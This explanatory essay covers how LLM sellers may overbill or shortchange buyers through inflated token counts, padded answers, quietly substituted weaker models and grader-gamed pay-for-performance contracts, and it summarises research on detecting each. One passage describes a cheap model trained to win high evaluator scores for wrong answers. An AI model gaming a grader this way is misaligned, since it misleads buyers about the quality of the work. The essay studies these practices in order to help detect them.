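When a provider overstates the token count, the buyer pays more for the same answer. Padding an answer also raises the bill, and it wastes the reader's time. Substituting a weaker model lowers the quality without changing the bill. A check for one of these practices will usually miss the others. For instance, an auditor who confirms the token count learns nothing about padding, because every token in a padded answer is real.

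### Counting the same words as more tokens

A seller can report a false token count because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus," written as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus." The seller could claim that the model wrote "Da," "ma," "s" and "cus," and charge for four tokens. The buyer gets the same word either way and cannot tell which tokens the model generated.

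They model the sale as a principal-agent problem, like the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's work. The seller's profit is

profit = (price × tokens reported) − cost of writing the answer − cost of finding a false count

When a provider charges by the token, its costs depend on how many tokens the model actually generates, so each extra token it reports is pure profit unless the false count is expensive to find.

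One remedy is to make sellers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. Most models choose only from a short list of likely tokens, and a strange split such as "Da," "ma," "s," "cus" would probably include a token not on the list. The seller then has to find a longer split that the model could plausibly have written. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

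But a seller doesn't need to find the longest split to make money. A simple method splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it is not. In a test on 600 prompts to a small Llama model, it inflated bills by up to 11.2% when the list of permitted tokens was long, 1.8% when it was shorter, and 0.28% when it was shorter still. The extra revenue generally exceeded the cost of the check. The method worked when the model ran at settings that make its writing more varied, such as those used for creative writing.

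These experiments show that sellers have an opportunity to overcharge. They do not show that any company does so.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the seller would gain by reporting the more expensive one, so a price that removes this incentive can depend only on the text. "Damascus" has eight characters however the seller splits it. To keep its average profit margin, a seller would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and an average of 0.25 tokens per character, the new price would be $2.50 per million characters.

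A seller that charges by the character would lose money on some answers, because its costs still depend on tokens. In tests of the Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable. The unprofitable ones were often responses to prompts in languages other than English, which take more tokens per character, so a seller might raise prices for those users or neglect them. Charging by the character also does not discourage long answers, and it cannot help with hidden reasoning, because the buyer has no text to count.

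### Auditing the count

An auditor can also look for false counts statistically. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) describe a method in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*. For each answer, the auditor calculates how many tokens the model would use on average to write the same text, and subtracts that from the number the seller reported. A running score starts at 1 and changes with each answer:

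new score = old score × (1 + weight × excess tokens)

If the seller is honest, the excess is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the expected score stays at 1. The auditor accuses the seller if the score exceeds 20, which happens to an honest seller at most 5% of the time. With the weight of 0.07 used for the Llama model, a score that started at 1 would grow by 21% with each answer if every answer had exactly three excess tokens, and would pass 20 on the sixteenth answer. With one excess token per answer, it would take 45 answers.

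Real answers vary, so detection can take longer. The audit caught simulated dishonest sellers within about 70 answers. It also checked honest sellers of three models 150 times each and never flagged one. A seller cannot avoid detection by becoming honest just before the audit, because the auditor can use old bills that customers saved.

The main limitation is that the auditor needs the model's token probabilities. Anyone can calculate these for a published model, but for a private model the developer would have to cooperate, either voluntarily or because a regulator compelled it to.

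Buyers can catch cruder errors without such access. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which are companies that resell access to models from many developers through a single connection. They counted the tokens themselves, multiplied the counts by each gateway's published prices, and allowed for the discount that many sellers give when a request repeats earlier text. Some of the charges did not match the published prices.

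### Answers that are longer than necessary

Padding is harder to define than a false count, because a longer answer may be a better one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that its Opus 4.7 model is wordy and that this makes it better at hard problems. The company earns more from the extra tokens when it charges by the token, but they aren't necessarily waste.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the seller is secretly pushing the model to write at length, rather than judging whether an answer is too long. The test sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an added request that should make the answer longer. An ordinary model writes much more with the request, but the request adds little if the seller is already pushing for length.

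The test uses 20 questions, or 40 requests. Chen and colleagues tried it on four models, varying the share of answers that the seller padded from none to all. Across that range, the test raised an alarm 85.1% of the time on average, and 94.4% with 50 questions. The false alarm rate averaged less than 2% but reached 7.3% for one model whose seller had only told it to be a helpful assistant.

Chen and colleagues then tested 15 third-party services that offer GPT models, and the test flagged seven. As they acknowledge, this does not prove padding, because nobody outside these services knows how they are set up. An innocent explanation is that newer models may respond less to a request for more detail. All seven flagged services advertised a model from the GPT-5 series, while the test flagged none of the four that advertised the older GPT-4o mini. Running the test on the same models through OpenAI's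 own service would help to settle this.

A limit on spending or on tokens per answer protects the buyer from the largest bills, but the buyer still can't tell whether the tokens were useful. When the reasoning is hidden, the buyer may also worry about getting too little of it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to check, without a trusted copy of the model for comparison, whether the seller delivered the level of reasoning effort the buyer chose.

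### A weaker model under the same name

A seller can reduce its costs by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory and often runs faster. It can also switch to a smaller model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well buyers could detect such substitutions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

They first trained software to recognize a model by its style, using 10,000 text samples from each version. In earlier research, this method had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. But it identified quantized versions correctly only about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

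A second method compares the distribution of a seller's answers with answers from a trusted copy. It had some success with large models when the seller replaced every answer, but did no better than chance when the seller replaced only 20% of them. In the example above, a seller who used the weaker model for every fifth answer would raise its average profit by 10%, from 0.6 to 0.66 cents, with little risk that this test would detect it.

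Standard benchmarks are no better at detecting a substituted model. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A dishonest seller could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

The best software evidence is the probability the model gave each token, which even quantization changes noticeably. To use it, the buyer needs a reference copy of the model, and the seller has to disclose the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI disclosed them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic disclosed none. Cai and colleagues think secure hardware is the strongest solution. The chip certifies which model it is running, so the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller. In their test, this slowed text output by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests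 at once, but sellers have to agree to use it, which is the harder problem.

Research on testing has since grown. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to detect partial substitution, which it calls dilution, from the text alone. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a cheaper method on 16 models from 10 families and estimates what share of answers came from a substitute.

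There is good evidence that some unofficial resellers falsely label the models they sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that offer models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell them. They identified 17 of these resellers, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and examined three in detail. Of the 24 models they tested on those three, 11 failed an identity test and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

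A drop in accuracy from 84% to 37% matters to the buyer whatever caused it, especially if the buyer is publishing research about the named model. Technical problems may explain some of the drop, and an identity test can make mistakes.

Lin and colleagues also found signs of substitution among the commercial gateways, and signs that some gateways delete the early part of a long conversation before passing it on. Doing so saves the gateway money, and the user may conclude that the model is forgetful. In memory tests, the researchers told each model a preference early in a conversation, changed it midway and asked about it at the end, after 25 exchanges. Some gateways did worse than expected on such tests.

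### Paying for answers that pass a test

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen's contracts, which the first section introduced, would remove the reason to substitute a weaker model. The buyer runs each answer through an automatic evaluator and pays according to the score. In the simplest case, an answer either passes and earns a bonus or fails and earns nothing. As in the captioning example, the good model is worth using only if the extra bonus it earns covers its extra cost:

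bonus × (pass rate of good model − pass rate of cheap model) ≥ extra cost of good model

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per answer and passes 60% of the time, while the good one costs 3 cents and passes 90% of the time. For the good model to be at least as profitable, 0.3 times the bonus must cover the extra 2 cents, so the bonus must be at least 6.7 cents. With a 6.7-cent bonus, the seller earns an average of about 3 cents per answer with either model.

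The buyer pays 6 cents on average for an answer that costs 3 cents to produce. The margin has to be that large because a provider using the cheap model would still earn the bonus most of the time. If the cheap model passed 80% of the time, the bonus would have to be 20 cents and the average payment 18 cents. Many buyers would then be better off asking for the cheap model and paying less.

Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from published test results for three sizes of Llama models. For programming, they used 974 beginners' problems and 164 problems from a harder set. The bonus had to be larger for the easier problems, because the small models did nearly as well on them as the large one. For both sets, the bonus had to be about 15% higher if the buyer didn't know the seller's costs and needed a contract that would work for any costs within a plausible range.

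In another test, on conversation, a separate language model graded answers to 80 prompts from 1 to 10. The best contract for limiting the buyer's largest possible payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a standard amount for most and extra for the very best. A contract designed to minimize the average payment paid only for top scores, which would make a seller's income unpredictable.

These results are calculated from test data, and no seller was working under the contracts. Real requests are also much more varied than test problems. A seller who could decline work would have a reason to avoid hard requests, which is a form of cream-skimming.

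The larger problem is that a seller may train its cheap model to score well with the evaluator, much as the captioning company tuned its system to the test calls. If the evaluator checks exactly what the buyer wants, this training improves the model. But a program that passes three tests can still fail on a fourth input, and a model that learns which answers a grader favors can earn high marks for wrong ones.

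Suppose training raises the cheap model's pass rate from 60% to 85% without making its answers more useful. At a bonus of 6.7 cents, the seller earns 4.7 cents per answer with the cheap model and 3 cents with the good one. The bonus would have to rise to 40 cents to make the good model worthwhile. If the cheap model's pass rate reached 90%, no bonus would be high enough.

The buyer can make this harder by keeping the tests secret and changing them often. A program that only appears to work is also less likely to pass when there are more tests, and programs in the harder set faced an average of 7.7 each, against three in the easier set. But if the tests are secret, the seller cannot check the results, and a buyer who runs the evaluator can save money by failing good answers. Saig and colleagues' model assumes that the buyer keeps its promise. In practice, the two sides might need a third party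 to hold the tests and grade the answers.

### Subscriptions as capitation

A flat monthly subscription removes the seller's reward for generating extra tokens. Like Medicare's fixed payment for a hospital stay, it lets the seller keep whatever money it doesn't spend on the service. The seller can save by limiting use, sending requests to a smaller model or shortening the model's reasoning.

In a hypothetical example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 requests, which cost the seller 4 cents each. The seller makes a profit of $8. If it shortens the model's reasoning, the cost per request falls to 2.5 cents and the profit rises to $12.50. But the answers also get worse, so users have to ask again. If each task takes 1.2 requests on average, the subscriber sends 360 requests and the profit falls to $11.

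Those repeated requests usefully restrain the seller, because it bears part of the cost of its own bad answers, whereas under a price per token it would charge for those answers. A usage limit weakens this restraint by shifting the burden of bad answers to the user. If the seller allows only 300 requests a month, its profit returns to $12.50 and the subscriber completes 250 tasks instead of 300.

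Limits are still reasonable. A subscriber who sent 1,000 requests at 4 cents each would cost the provider $40 and pay $20, so without a limit light users would have to subsidize heavy ones. A limit's effect on quality depends on whether failed requests count against it.

### Faults and choices at Anthropic

Subscribers often suspect that a company has secretly made its model worse to save money. Anthropic has published unusually detailed explanations of two cases in which users suspected this, and they make it possible to tell which causes were accidents and which were decisions.

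Users complained about the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and Anthropic blamed three unrelated technical faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic also said it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, according to InfoQ (2025). The company's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on September 17.

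This explanation is plausible, though outsiders cannot fully check it. Broken code in an answer saves the seller no money. The misdirected requests are harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell a routing error from a deliberate switch to something cheaper.

The second episode, in spring 2026, involved choices as well as a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant, Claude Code, and related products.

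| Change | Dates in 2026 | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | A choice, to shorten long waits and make users' limits last longer |
| Deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug in a change that should have deleted it once |
| Told the model to keep its text short | April 16 to April 20 | A choice, to make a wordy model briefer |

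The lower reasoning effort is the closest to skimping, since it reduced the computing used for each request. Anthropic told users about the change inside the product and let them switch back. In the company's own tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter for most tasks. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible, which shows how strongly a seller can influence users by choosing the default. The company later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

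The bug made Claude forgetful and stopped the system from reusing earlier work, which made requests more expensive to process. It therefore does not look like an attempt to save money. Some users reached their limits faster than expected, so they got fewer answers as well as worse ones. Anthropic believes this happened because the system was no longer reusing earlier work.

The instruction to be brief illustrates how the two forms of payment differ. Shorter answers reduce revenue for a seller paid by the token but save money for one paid by subscription. Anthropic gave wordiness as its reason for the instruction and did not mention cost. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

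On April 23, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions more broadly and to introduce risky changes gradually.

### Competition, reputation and public tests

Competition restrains sellers only if buyers compare what the work costs them rather than the price per token. A dishonest seller could advertise a token price 20% below a rival's, report 25% more tokens, and earn the same amount per answer while attracting the rival's customers who compare token prices. A business that does the same kind of work every day can instead compare the cost of a finished task. If one seller charges $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 per task, and another charges $6 and uses 4,000, the first costs 2 cents per task and the second 2.4 cents. This comparison accounts for both false counts and padding, but the business still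 has to check that the tasks were done well.

Reputation gives large developers a strong reason to treat customers fairly. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort after about five weeks because of complaints, and it had to explain itself in public. Small resellers have much less reputation to lose. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared.

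Even a well-known company's reputation suffers only if someone notices the problem. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that carmakers falsified emissions data despite being famous and heavily regulated. A token count that is 2% too high would produce no complaints, whereas a programming assistant that forgets what it is doing annoys thousands of people at once.

Public benchmarks help buyers choose a model but are a weak check on what a seller delivers afterward. Testers usually reach a model through the developer's programming interface, or API, which the developer sells by the token. Anthropic says the changes in spring 2026 did not affect its API, so a benchmark run there would have shown no decline while Claude Code users were getting worse results. A benchmark score for the official model also does not measure the version a reseller provides.

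A buyer can do better by regularly running a private set of its own past tasks, which the seller is unlikely to recognize, through the same product its staff use. A larger set can detect smaller drops in quality. With 200 tasks, a fall from 90% to 80% correct would stand out from chance, but a fall to 87% would not. To detect that smaller drop reliably, the buyer would need about 1,800 tasks in each round, if it used new ones each time.
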